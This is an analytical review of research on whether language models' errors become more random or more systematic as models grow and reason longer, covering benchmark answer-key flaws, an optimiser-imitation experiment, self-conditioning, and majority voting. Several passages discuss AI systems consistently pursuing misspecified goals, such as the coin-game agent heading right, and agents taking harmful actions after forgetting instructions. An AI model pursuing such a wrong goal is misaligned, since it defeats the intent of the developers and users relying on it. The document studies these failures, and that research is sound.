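Even a rate this low makes a big difference when a model is nearly always right. If the wrong keys were spread evenly over five groups of 1,140 questions, each group would contain about 21. A model that got 99% of the correctly keyed questions right would make only about 11 real mistakes each time it went through an easy group. If it always gave the true answer to the 21 wrongly keyed questions, it would be marked wrong on them every time, and these systematic errors would make up about two thirds of its measured error.

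About half of the wrong keys are in two subjects, virology (33) and college chemistry (21). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on the virology questions as published and 93% on those without flaws. Many of the wrong virology keys belong to simple questions, such as which option describes a pandemic. A model would probably answer those quickly and the same way every time, which would put them in the easy groups, where wrong keys affect the share most. College chemistry questions may take longer, so it is hard to guess how the wrong keys are distributed across the groups overall.

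Flawed questions can add random error, or no measured error, instead of systematic error. Gema and colleagues estimate that 1.54% of MMLU questions have more than one correct answer, and a model that alternates between two correct answers would appear to make random errors. They also found that in professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the others, perhaps because they had memorised the published answers. A model that gives a memorised wrong answer is marked correct, so the flaw causes no measured error.

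Checks of GPQA have been less thorough and cover only Diamond, a high-quality subset of 198 questions. Expert validators reviewed all 198 for *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of worked solutions with annotated mistakes. The researchers marked seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable because the validators disagreed with the questions' expert writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had also expressed doubt.

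Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys by comparing the answers of 114 models. They used a method from educational testing, which estimates how able each test-taker is and how each question behaves. In their version, the chance that a model's answer matches the key is

$$c+(d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ sets how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases, so the chance of a match goes from $c$ for a very weak model to $d$ for a very strong one. Land and Bikel fitted every question twice, once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once with $d$ fixed at 0. If 0 fits better, stronger models match the answer key less often, and the method flags the question.

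Land and Bikel's method flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions that they fitted, or 3.6%, as suspect. Across the seven benchmarks they examined, strong language models judged 81% of the flagged questions to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer. Land and Bikel didn't check the GPQA suspects this way because that would take specialists. A question with a correct key and a very tempting wrong answer could also be flagged. The fit leaves out questions on which every generative model gave the same answer, so the six don't include any key that all of those models reject.

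Hägele and colleagues apparently used a larger version of GPQA than the 198-question Diamond subset, since they report 17,920 responses for each model and budget, which is not a multiple of 198. Questions outside Diamond are probably flawed more often.

Land and Bikel's work also suggests a correction to the first example, which assumed that small models know the true answer to questions with wrong answer keys. A weak model often guesses, and some of its guesses will match the wrong key, while a strong model nearly always gives the true answer and is marked wrong for it. Systematic error on these questions therefore rises with model size, so wrong keys would make the random share of error on easy questions fall even more steeply than in the table.

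### Sorting by the largest model

The way Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions could also create part of the pattern. They grouped the questions by how long the 32B model reasoned, and a model's answers vary more on questions it reasons about for longer. The sorting therefore tends to order the questions by how much the answers of the 32B model in particular vary, from least in the group with the shortest reasoning to most in the group with the longest.

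A smaller model is unsure about a somewhat different set of questions, so its random share will be lower than the 32B model's on the hard questions and higher on the easy ones. The share would then rise with model size in the hard group and fall in the easy group, even if size had no effect. The trend might look gradual, because a 14B model probably has more in common with the 32B model than a 1B model does. Reasoning lengths correlate across sizes, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

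All sizes of Qwen3 had nearly identical results on GPQA when the questions were sorted by each model's own reasoning lengths, which is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of size. The comparison isn't exact, since the same reasoning length may correspond to different questions in different models.

### Testing the explanations

Anyone could test most of these explanations on the released data, without running a model again.

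To test the effect of wrong keys, one could use the labels that Gema and colleagues published for their 5,700 questions to remove the flawed ones from the MMLU results. Recomputing the shares would then show how much of the fall on easy questions is due to the flawed questions. If wrong keys are the main cause, the share on easy questions should stop falling with model size and might rise. If it still falls, the larger models must be making persistent mistakes of their own. GPQA has no comparable labels for the full set, but one could look for questions on which accuracy drops steadily from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest.

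Separating the effect of accuracy requires comparing the models on questions that they answer with similar accuracy. For each model, one could take the questions it gets right in 60% to 80% of runs and compute the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question are identical. A lower index for the 32B model would mean that its wrong answers are more varied even at similar accuracy, while a similar index would mean that accuracy explains the rise. It would be best to select the questions using half of the runs and compute the index from the other half, because some questions will fall in the 60% to 80% range by luck.

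The sorting problem is the easiest to check. The researchers could sort the questions by the smallest model's reasoning lengths, or by the average across all model sizes, and see whether the share on hard questions still rises.

No one seems to have repeated the size comparison on models from 2026 or on open models with more than 32 billion parameters. Running newer models on MMLU would reveal little, because they probably get nearly all the sound questions right, and much of their remaining error would come from the flawed ones. A useful repeat would need harder questions with carefully checked answers, and a family of models whose accuracy on them ranges from poor to nearly perfect. If the hill-shaped curve is right, the random share on a fixed set of hard questions should rise and then fall as the models get larger. If larger models become more erratic on hard questions, their wrong answers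 should also become more varied at equal accuracy.

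## Proposed explanations and a controlled test

Hägele and colleagues give two reasons to expect the random share of error to rise in language models, and they trained very small models on an artificial task to study the question under controlled conditions. They write that they did not investigate, in theory or by experiment, what causes the rise in language models. Other researchers have studied related failures, such as models making one mistake and then continuing to make more.

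Most of the proposed explanations account for why models make more errors on long tasks. Explaining why a larger share of the error is random is harder. If a longer task causes the same mistake in every run, total error rises but the random share falls.

### Language models as dynamical systems

A dynamical system is anything whose next state depends on its current state, such as a pendulum or the weather. A language model is one because each token it writes depends on the text so far. An optimiser is a dynamical system that always moves to reduce one fixed quantity. Hägele and colleagues argue that optimisers have "measure zero" among dynamical systems, which means that a system drawn at random would have no chance of being an optimiser, just as a random number between 0 and 10 has no chance of being exactly 7. They add in their blog post that the number of constraints needed to guarantee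 steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the system's state. On this view, larger models are harder to turn into optimisers because they can do more things.

RobertM called this a vacuous attempt to define away the possibility of superintelligence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* includes a rebuttal by the model Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero. Language models do both, because training pushes them towards useful behaviour instead of picking a system at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was the point, since developers have to work hard to get almost every interesting property.

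His reply saves the argument, but the argument then predicts little. If few systems pursue any goal consistently, and few have the right goal, we still don't know which of the two training will achieve first. The measure-zero claim also applies only to perfect optimisers. A random number between 0 and 10 has zero chance of being exactly 7 but a 2% chance of falling within 0.1 of it, and a near-perfect optimiser could be just as useful or dangerous as a perfect one.

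A model can make systematic errors without being an optimiser, so even if larger models were worse optimisers, the random share of their error would not necessarily rise.

RobertM added that AI companies are working hard to build systems that solve very hard problems over long periods, and that such systems would have to be coherent optimisers. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the companies are trying to reduce total error and put no meaningful pressure on how it splits into systematic and random parts. That may be true of their aims, but the split can change without anyone intending it. The larger Qwen3 models had less of both kinds of error, but the two fell at different rates, and presumably nobody at Alibaba was aiming for that.

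### Training small models to imitate an optimiser

For the controlled test, Hägele and colleagues trained models to copy an optimiser step by step. The optimiser's job was to find the lowest point of the function

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\,(x-b)^{T}A\,(x-b)$$

Here $x$ is a position given by four numbers, $b$ is the lowest point, and the matrix $A$ sets how sharply the function curves in each direction. The researchers generated $A$ at random with a condition number of 50, so the function curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, like a long, narrow valley. The optimiser used steepest descent, taking steps of length 0.005 in whichever direction the function fell fastest.

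They ran this optimiser from 20,000 random starting points for 4,096 steps each, which produced about 80 million pairs of a position and the step taken from it. They held back a tenth of the paths for checking and trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on the rest to predict the step from the position. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and wrote each number as a series of tokens for its sign, exponent and digits.

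The training data contained only positions that the real optimiser had visited. In the test, a model ran for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. The model predicted a step, the software added it to the position, and the model predicted the next step from there, so any errors affected its later inputs. Its only input was the current position, not the path it had taken.

The systematic error is the squared distance from the lowest point to the average final position, and the random error is the average squared distance of the final positions from that average. Both distances are weighted by $A$, so errors in steep directions count for more and the total error is twice the average value of $f$.

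As the models got larger, systematic error fell much faster than random error. The random share of error also rose with the number of steps in every model. In the smaller models it levelled off at a lower value, when they could no longer follow the correct path and stopped making progress. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

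Unlike in the other experiments, all the random error here comes from differences between the 4,096 starting points. The models always chose the most likely token (greedy decoding), so a second run from the same starting point would have followed the same path. A new starting point changes the problem itself and can make the route much longer, so this error is not comparable to the variation from changing the example questions on GPQA, which leaves the problem the same.

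### How a perfect optimiser would score

Even an optimiser that makes no mistakes can have a high and rising random share by this measure. In a simpler example, not from the paper, the positions lie on a line with the minimum at 0. They start spread evenly between 1 and 3, and each step moves them all the same small distance towards 0. The average position gets closer to 0, but the positions stay as far apart as they started until the nearest ones arrive.

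| Distance travelled | Systematic error | Random error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 2.5 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.81 |

Suppose that a small model copies the optimiser perfectly for a distance of 1 and then gets stuck, while a larger one gets stuck after 2.5. Random error's share of the total levels off at 0.25 for the small model and 0.81 for the larger one. The larger model also reduces systematic error far more than random error. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern, but here the larger model is just a better copy of a perfectly reliable optimiser.

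The example has one dimension instead of four, and it works only if the starting points lie mostly to one side of the lowest point, as they probably did in the real experiment. If they had been spread evenly around it, their average would have been at the lowest point, and the random share would have started at 1 and could not have risen.

This would be easy to check by running the original optimiser from the same 4,096 starting points and computing its random share after each step. If its share rises like the largest model's, the experiment provides no evidence that larger models are less reliable.

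### Inability and wrong goals

RobertM made a different objection to the optimiser experiment, arguing that systematic error caused by a lack of ability differs from systematic error caused by a lack of propensity. The small models erred because they were too weak to follow the path, not because they had adopted another goal. RobertM concluded that the result provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems.

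Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found this confusing, because a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, which a lack of ability can cause. He asked whether RobertM meant "intention". Johnston, the commenter who defended parts of the paper, thought that RobertM had ignored the main result. Johnston saw the faster fall in systematic error as evidence that models learn the right target before they become good optimisers, though the strength of that evidence is unsettled.

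RobertM's objection seems right. The measure treats both kinds of failure alike, as Sohl-Dickstein's reply implies, but the paper takes systematic error to represent consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In the example above, a model that gets stuck early has mostly systematic error because it nearly always stops short on the same side. A larger model may get further without having learned a better goal.

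The experiment also gave the models no plausible wrong goal to learn, since every path in the training data led towards the lowest point of one function. A better test would train models on data that fits two goals, then test them where the goals differ. Johnston mentioned a case like this, in which an agent trained to collect a coin in a platform game learned to travel to the right instead. For the optimiser task, researchers could mark the lowest point in every training example, then move the mark during testing. A model that learned to head for the mark would consistently end up in the wrong place.

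Hägele and colleagues divide systematic error into error from the model not meeting its training objective and error from that objective differing from what the developers intended. They believe the second kind was negligible in their tasks. But they expect it to persist as models improve, while the first kind and the random error shrink towards zero. They therefore worry that where developers specify the objective badly, the second kind would come to dominate and the random share of error would approach zero.

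### Errors that build up

The other reason Hägele and colleagues give is that variance usually builds up over a series of steps unless something corrects it. They expect correction to be difficult for an agent acting in the real world because it often can't undo what it has done.

But systematic error builds up too, and it does so faster. Suppose each step adds an independent random error with variance $s^2$ and also pushes the result a distance $m$ in a fixed direction. After $t$ steps without correction, the random error is $ts^2$ and the systematic error is $t^2m^2$, so

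$$\text{random share}=\frac{1}{1+t\,m^2/s^2}$$

If the push is a tenth as large as the typical random error, the random share of the error is 0.99 after one step, 0.50 after 100 steps and 0.09 after 1,000. A build-up of errors therefore explains why total error grows, but it makes the random share fall unless the push is zero. Independent slips in pass-or-fail tasks also increase total error while reducing the random share.

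Correcting errors during a run can also raise the random share. If each step removes a tenth of the error that has built up so far, the random error levels off at about $5.3s^2$ and the systematic error at $100m^2$. With the same small push as before, the random share settles at 0.84, whereas without correction it falls towards 0. Averaging several runs lowers the random share, because it removes only random error. Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to behave like averaging, but correction during a run might not.

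A model's ability to correct itself seems partly separate from the length of task it can manage. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) tested models on chains of tasks with checkable answers. GPT-5 completed the longest chains and recovered from errors most often, but some smaller models also recovered well despite managing only moderately long chains.

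### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The calculation above treats each step as independent of the last, but an early mistake can make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

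Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3 32B without reasoning, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The models also became less accurate on individual turns as the runs went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen percentage of mistakes, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With no mistakes in the history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so the length of the text did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a history without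 mistakes, but mistakes in the history made them less accurate too.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on correct final answers may make models less likely to continue a pattern in the text. The models also had no access to their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers.

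This makes self-conditioning an unlikely explanation for the rising random share, because the main models that Hägele and colleagues tested were reasoning models. Self-conditioning is most plausible for Sonnet 4 on the coding tasks, where it reasoned only before its first action and so may have behaved more like a non-reasoning model afterward. But the random share rose most steeply for o3-mini.

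Self-conditioning also wouldn't raise the random share on the coding tasks just by concentrating mistakes in runs that go wrong early, because error is calculated separately for each unit test and then summed. If two tests each pass in half the runs, the share is 0.5 whether they fail in the same runs or in different ones. Self-conditioning can affect the share only by changing how often tests pass. If all the tests in a task pass equally often, a lower pass rate lowers the share. But the share can rise if some tests rarely pass and others go from passing nearly every time to failing in some runs.

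Agents do seem to get stuck repeating their own mistakes in practice. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for cases where the agent repeated earlier errors until the run failed. They estimate that these cases made up about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a shopping test, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough because whether a step was correct is often a matter of opinion.

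Simple slips are rare in strong reasoning models. Sinha and colleagues also asked models to add up many numbers in a single turn and looked for the longest list that each model added correctly at least 80% of the time. This was 2,176 numbers for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If slips are independent, GPT-5 makes about one every 9,800 steps and Sonnet 4 about one every 1,900. Reasoning about chemistry is harder than addition, but these rates suggest that varied answers on GPQA come more from weighing arguments differently than from slips.

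### Dead ends in reasoning

Earlier steps can also cause later errors within a single piece of reasoning. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a model abandons an approach. They collected 16 runs from each of ten reasoning models on 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. They then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to diagram the steps in each run and mark those that belonged to abandoned attempts.

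For all ten models and on both sets, runs with a larger fraction of abandoned steps were less accurate than other runs on the same question. Longer runs were also less accurate for most models, whereas Hägele and colleagues found similar accuracy in the longer and shorter halves of their median split. Both results could hold if length has only a slight effect on accuracy, because even a small difference can be statistically significant with thousands of runs. The results may also differ because Feng and colleagues left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong.

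Feng and colleagues then edited the reasoning to test whether the abandoned attempts did any harm. They took 240 runs that had ended in a wrong answer, 80 from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They cut each run off after an abandoned attempt and had the model continue from there eight times, with the attempt left in, deleted or replaced by a short summary.

| Model and abandoned attempt | Left in | Deleted | Summarised |
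|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

The table shows how often the models went on to reach the correct answer. Deleting the abandoned attempt raised that rate by 8 to 14 percentage points, so abandoned ideas still affect a model's later reasoning. All the runs had originally ended in wrong answers, so their dead ends were probably more misleading than most, and the figures may overstate the harm dead ends do in general.

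Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that models' natural error correction is very ineffective, although they also suspect that larger thinking budgets help by improving it. Both could be true if models correct some mistakes but are still influenced by the ones they leave uncorrected.

Dead ends could explain why long runs on the same question give different answers. If chance decides which wrong approach a model tries, and that approach keeps influencing the answer, answers will vary between runs. But if the model tries the same wrong approach in nearly every run, the errors will be systematic. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy but not whether the wrong answers matched, so we can't tell which is more common. Their 11,520 continuations could help settle this. If dead ends make answers vary, continuations from different runs on the same question should reach the same answer more often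 once the dead ends are removed.

### Forgetting, missing information and gaps in values

On LessWrong, a reader of the paper proposed dividing the failures into three kinds, mainly with harmful actions by agents in mind. In the first, the model takes in an important instruction early on, but the instruction loses its influence as the model works through thousands of tokens. In the second, the model never learns about a danger because it doesn't ask a question or look something up. In the third, the model has all the relevant information but acts badly because of a gap in its values.

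The reader expected forgetting to cause most of the random error and to become more common as tasks get longer, while the other two causes would stay roughly constant. This expectation came partly from experience with Claude as a coding agent, which would start building something that no longer solved the original problem.

The proposal includes two tests. To detect forgetting, researchers would repeat the important information just before the model decides and see whether it then acts correctly. To detect a failure to seek information, they would give the model an explicit way to ask for more before it acts. Any failures that persist in both tests would count as gaps in values. No one appears to have published results from either test.

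The closest evidence on forgetting comes from the addition task, where the dictionary was at the start of the text and the models needed it on every turn. Sinha and colleagues found that the largest models could still use it almost perfectly on turn 100 if there were no mistakes in the history. So early information doesn't inevitably lose its influence, at least when a model has to keep using it. An instruction that matters only once, after hours of other work, might lose its influence more easily.

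The first test could count some gaps in values as forgetting, because a reminder might also change the behaviour of a model that remembered the instruction but gave it too little weight. Forgetting can also produce systematic rather than random error, for example if an agent loses track of the same requirement in all thirty runs. A GPQA question is usually short and contains no early instruction about safety, so forgetting such instructions can't explain the rise there.

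The coding tasks would be better for testing whether forgetting causes the rise. Researchers could run each agent thirty times as before and another thirty times with the problem report repeated every fifty messages. If forgetting is the cause, the random share should increase less with the number of actions in the runs with reminders.

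## Independent evidence on whether wrong answers repeat

Averaging several runs should remove most of a model's error if that error is mostly random, but should hardly help if it is mostly systematic. Hägele and colleagues tried averaging with one model, and other researchers have since measured how often wrong answers repeat. Some of them found that reasoning makes wrong answers repeat more. This can be true even if errors become more random as reasoning gets longer, because the two results come from different comparisons and measures.

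### Averaging many runs

For the averaging experiment, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 runs of o4-mini on every GPQA question. They formed ten non-overlapping groups of runs, averaged the stated probabilities within each group and treated each average as one answer. They repeated this with different group sizes, up to 32 runs. Doubling the group size halved the random error, while systematic error stayed the same.

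Both results follow from theory. If a single run has systematic error $B$ and random error $V$, the average of $E$ independent runs has a total squared error of

$$B+\frac{V}{E}$$

Averaging $E$ independent runs divides the variance by $E$ because their deviations partly cancel. The long-run average answer is the same for single runs and groups of runs, so $B$ can't change. The experiment therefore confirms that the runs were independent, but it would have given the same result for a model with mostly systematic error.

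Averaging helps more when a larger share of the error is random. The model that answered the chemistry question correctly in twelve of thirty runs has a squared error of 1.20, of which 0.48 is systematic and the rest random. Averaging 32 of its runs would cut the error by 58%, to 0.50. Averaging would not help the model that always answers D, because none of its error is random.

When the researchers repeated the analysis with cross-entropy, systematic error fell slightly as the groups grew. They attribute the drop to the tiny constant they add to avoid probabilities of zero. It could also come from combining runs with an ordinary average, since the central answer for cross-entropy is a geometric mean. Larger groups move the central answer towards the ordinary average, which reduces systematic error on questions where the most confident runs are wrong.

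A more informative test measures how much of the total error averaging removes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) did this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using questions whose answers people can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. The researchers measured error in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

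They split a model's squared error into three parts: the square of its average error over all questions, $\mu^2$; the variance of its average error from question to question, $A$; and the variance between runs on the same question, $B$. (This $B$ is random error, unlike the $B$ above.) The average of $N$ runs then has an expected squared error of $\mu^2+A+B/N$. For the median model, $A$ made up 90.6% of $A+B$. Averaging doesn't reduce $\mu^2$ either, so random error was at most about 9% of that model's squared error.

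Averaging thirty answers reduced the size of the error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at best. If the answers had scattered around the truth, the error would have fallen by 74% to 79%. Part of the shared error came from every model overestimating quantities below around two million and underestimating larger ones, but this pattern explained only 17% of $A$ in the median model.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the models see each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error shared by all of a model's answers to a question was almost unchanged.

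These results show how low the random share of error can be, but they don't test whether it rises with reasoning length, because the researchers switched off the models' thinking modes. They also used a temperature of 0.4, which keeps answers similar. But raising it to 1.0 changed the error of a team's combined answer by only about 1%, so the low temperature doesn't explain why averaging helped so little.

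### Reasoning on and off

Althoubi ran the most careful test of whether reasoning makes wrong answers repeat, published in September 2026. It uses the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If $n$ runs on a question are wrong, and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If four of six wrong runs answer A and the other two answer C, this gives $(12+2)/30$, or 0.47. The index for a set of questions is the average over the questions with at least two wrong runs.

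Users can switch reasoning on or off in Qwen3 models, which allows a fairer comparison than one between two different models that also differ in size and training. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, counting each mode as a separate model, along with two Olmo 3 reasoning models and two Gemma 3 models. Each model answered 1,171 questions eight times. The questions came from MATH-500, two sets of competition mathematics (AIME and AMC), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options.

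| Model | Reasoning | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | On | 0.509 | 0.771 | 0.748 |
| Qwen3 8B | Off | 0.379 | 0.650 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3 32B | On | 0.487 | 0.744 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3 32B | Off | 0.297 | 0.609 | 0.590 |
| Olmo 3 7B | On | 0.480 | 0.662 | 0.624 |
| Olmo 3 32B | On | 0.707 | 0.718 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 0.408 | 0.620 | 0.631 |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 0.441 | 0.722 | 0.640 |

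Before the analysis, Althoubi predicted in writing that the index on MATH-500 would be above 0.45 for every reasoning model and below it for every other model. All eight models fell on the predicted side. Five of the study's other 15 written predictions failed. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the reasoning model had the higher index in 14 of the 16 pairings on each benchmark, and all the exceptions involved Gemma 3 and Olmo 3.

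Switching reasoning on raised the index for both sizes of Qwen3 on all five question sets, with a median increase of 0.13. If rises and falls were equally likely, all ten comparisons would show a rise about one time in a thousand. That calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, but they aren't fully so, because they come from only two sets of weights.

The difference in accuracy between the two modes could make the comparison misleading. On MATH-500, Qwen3 8B had at least two wrong runs on 117 questions with reasoning off but on only 25 with it on. Those 25 may each have an especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes had at least two wrong runs. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions, but in the other nine the index still rose, by a median of 0.12.

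Most of these differences are uncertain individually. In the study's table, only three of the nine intervals exclude zero, although the caption says four. Two of the three are for GPQA Diamond, which had the most usable questions and is the set closest to the one Hägele and colleagues used.

Wrong answer keys may account for some of the rise, but probably only a small part. On a wrongly keyed question, a model that reasons well gives the true answer every time and gets a collision index of 1. *FindTheFlaws* marked seven GPQA Diamond questions as unreliable. If Qwen3 8B had an index of 1 on all seven with reasoning on, and its usual index of about 0.64 with reasoning off, they would contribute about 0.03 of the 0.13 rise.

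Althoubi also points out that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers on MATH-500 from 522 to 339 for the 8B model. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will give fewer distinct wrong answers, even if its remaining mistakes are just as varied.

A second team, Shen and Yao (2026), reached a similar conclusion in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*. They looked at MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions on which a majority vote over twenty runs was wrong. On many of these questions, every wrong run gave the same answer. Wrong runs agreed with each other more in models designed for reasoning and in larger models. But a vote can fail only if one wrong answer is popular, so choosing questions this way makes repetition look more common than it is across all mistakes.

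They also asked Qwen3 8B to answer first without reasoning and then with it. When its first answer to an MMLU-Pro question was wrong, it repeated that answer after reasoning in 26% of cases. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems about short stories, it did so in 62% of cases. Reasoning often changed a wrong first answer, but how often depended heavily on the task.

### What repeated errors do to voting

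More repetition should make majority voting less useful. Shen and Yao give the exact condition. Let $p$ be the fraction of runs that are correct and $c$ the fraction of wrong runs that give the most common wrong answer. With enough runs, a vote finds the correct answer if

$$p>c\,(1-p)$$

If a model is right in 40% of runs, a vote across many runs picks the right answer as long as the most common wrong answer makes up less than two thirds of the wrong runs. Above that share, adding runs makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

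On MATH-500, voting over eight runs instead of using one raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. Althoubi shows that this comparison is misleading as evidence of the expected damage, because the reasoning models were already right about 96% of the time and had much less to gain. Voting achieved 25% of the possible gain in both groups. On the other four sets, it achieved 16% for the reasoning models and 9% for the others.

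With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models got 14% of questions right in fewer than half of their runs, compared with 37% with reasoning off. Repeated mistakes can spoil a vote on these questions, so repetition mattered less often with reasoning on. But voting may have worked worse where repetition did matter. When a model got a question right at least once but in fewer than half of its runs, the vote found the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. There were too few such questions to rule out chance.

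Switching reasoning off to get more varied mistakes would do more harm than good, because the Qwen3 models were 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate without it. Giving more weight to confident runs didn't help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on every model and question set, 280 combinations in all, and none was significantly better than an ordinary vote.

### How both findings can hold

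The collision index is calculated only from wrong answers, while the random share also depends on how often a model is right. Suppose a model gets a four-option question right in half its runs. If its wrong runs all give the same answer, the collision index is 1, but the random share of squared error is still 0.5 because the model switches between that answer and the correct one. If the wrong runs are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the index is 1/3 and the share is 0.67.

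At a fixed accuracy, the random share of error falls when wrong answers repeat more. But reasoning also changes accuracy, which can raise the share. On GPQA Diamond, switching reasoning on raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B from 50.8% to 62.9% and its collision index from 0.650 to 0.771. If every question had these average values, the random share of squared error would rise from 0.59 to 0.67. Accuracy varies a lot between questions, which lowers both shares and could reverse their order, so this calculation shows only that the random share can rise even when wrong answers repeat more.

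The studies also make different comparisons. Althoubi compares a model that reasons with the same model answering without a reasoning phase. Hägele and colleagues compare short and long reasoning by a model that always reasons. Reasoning could make a model's mistakes more alike overall even if its longest runs disagree more than its shortest ones. The first result would help someone decide whether to switch reasoning on, and the second would help them decide which answers to check.

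The two results would be harder to reconcile if wrong answers also repeated more in long runs than in short ones. The extra disagreement in the long half of the median split would then have to come entirely from some runs being right and others wrong. Althoubi released the answer and output length for every run, so anyone could check whether wrong answers repeat more in long runs, but with eight runs per question, few questions would have two wrong runs in each half. The original data, with thirty runs per question, would allow a better test.

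### Mistakes that survive every run

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats in every sample. They recorded a model's answer at temperature 0 and, if it was wrong, sampled fifteen more answers at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all sixteen answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, using questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions.

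Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models got larger, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. This agrees with Hägele and colleagues' finding that random errors make up a smaller share of larger models' errors on easy questions. It fits less well with their finding that systematic error fell with size in every group of questions.

The strict definition may explain part of the difference. A model that gives the same wrong answer in 90% of runs has only a 21% chance of giving it fifteen times in a row, but at 99% the chance is 86%. A mistake that a smaller model makes most of the time can therefore become a self-consistent error if a larger model makes it almost every time. The number of self-consistent errors could then stay level even if the larger model corrects some of the smaller model's mistakes, because it repeats others more consistently.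 Wrong reference answers would also help keep the number level.

Self-consistent errors are hard to catch by comparing runs. Semantic entropy, a common check, measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, it scored 0.88 at separating inconsistent errors from correct answers but only 0.46 for self-consistent errors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The low score is almost unavoidable, because the check relies on disagreement between answers and these errors were selected for having none.

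The study covers only older models without built-in reasoning and mostly easy questions. The table of collision indices gives some evidence on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, the index was higher in the larger model for Olmo 3 and Gemma 3, but lower for Qwen3, with reasoning on or off. Shen and Yao found more repetition in larger models on the questions where voting failed. These results do not suggest that larger models generally make more varied mistakes on hard questions. The rise in the random share that Hägele and colleagues found on hard questions may therefore be due more to rising accuracy than to more varied mistakes, although neither study compared model sizes at equal accuracy.

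### A misleading passage in an economics exam

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, reports that reasoning models gave less stable answers, which seems to favour the opposite view. Thirty-eight models answered sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage that looked important. Each model answered every version five times at temperature 0. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and reasoning did not detectably reduce this effect.

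The study scores consistency by how often the answer changed over the five runs. Five identical answers score 1, and each change subtracts 0.2. The average score was about 0.87.

| Models | Accuracy without passage | Accuracy with passage | Change in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 that reason by default | 66.5% | 55.1% | −0.015 |
| 16 that can reason but did not | 54.9% | 42.1% | +0.009 |
| 5 with no reasoning mode | 44.3% | 30.4% | +0.017 |

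Akimitsu concludes that the passage makes reasoning models give inconsistent answers, while models with no reasoning mode repeat the same wrong answer. The difference between the groups is statistically significant but small, and the group with no reasoning mode has only five models.

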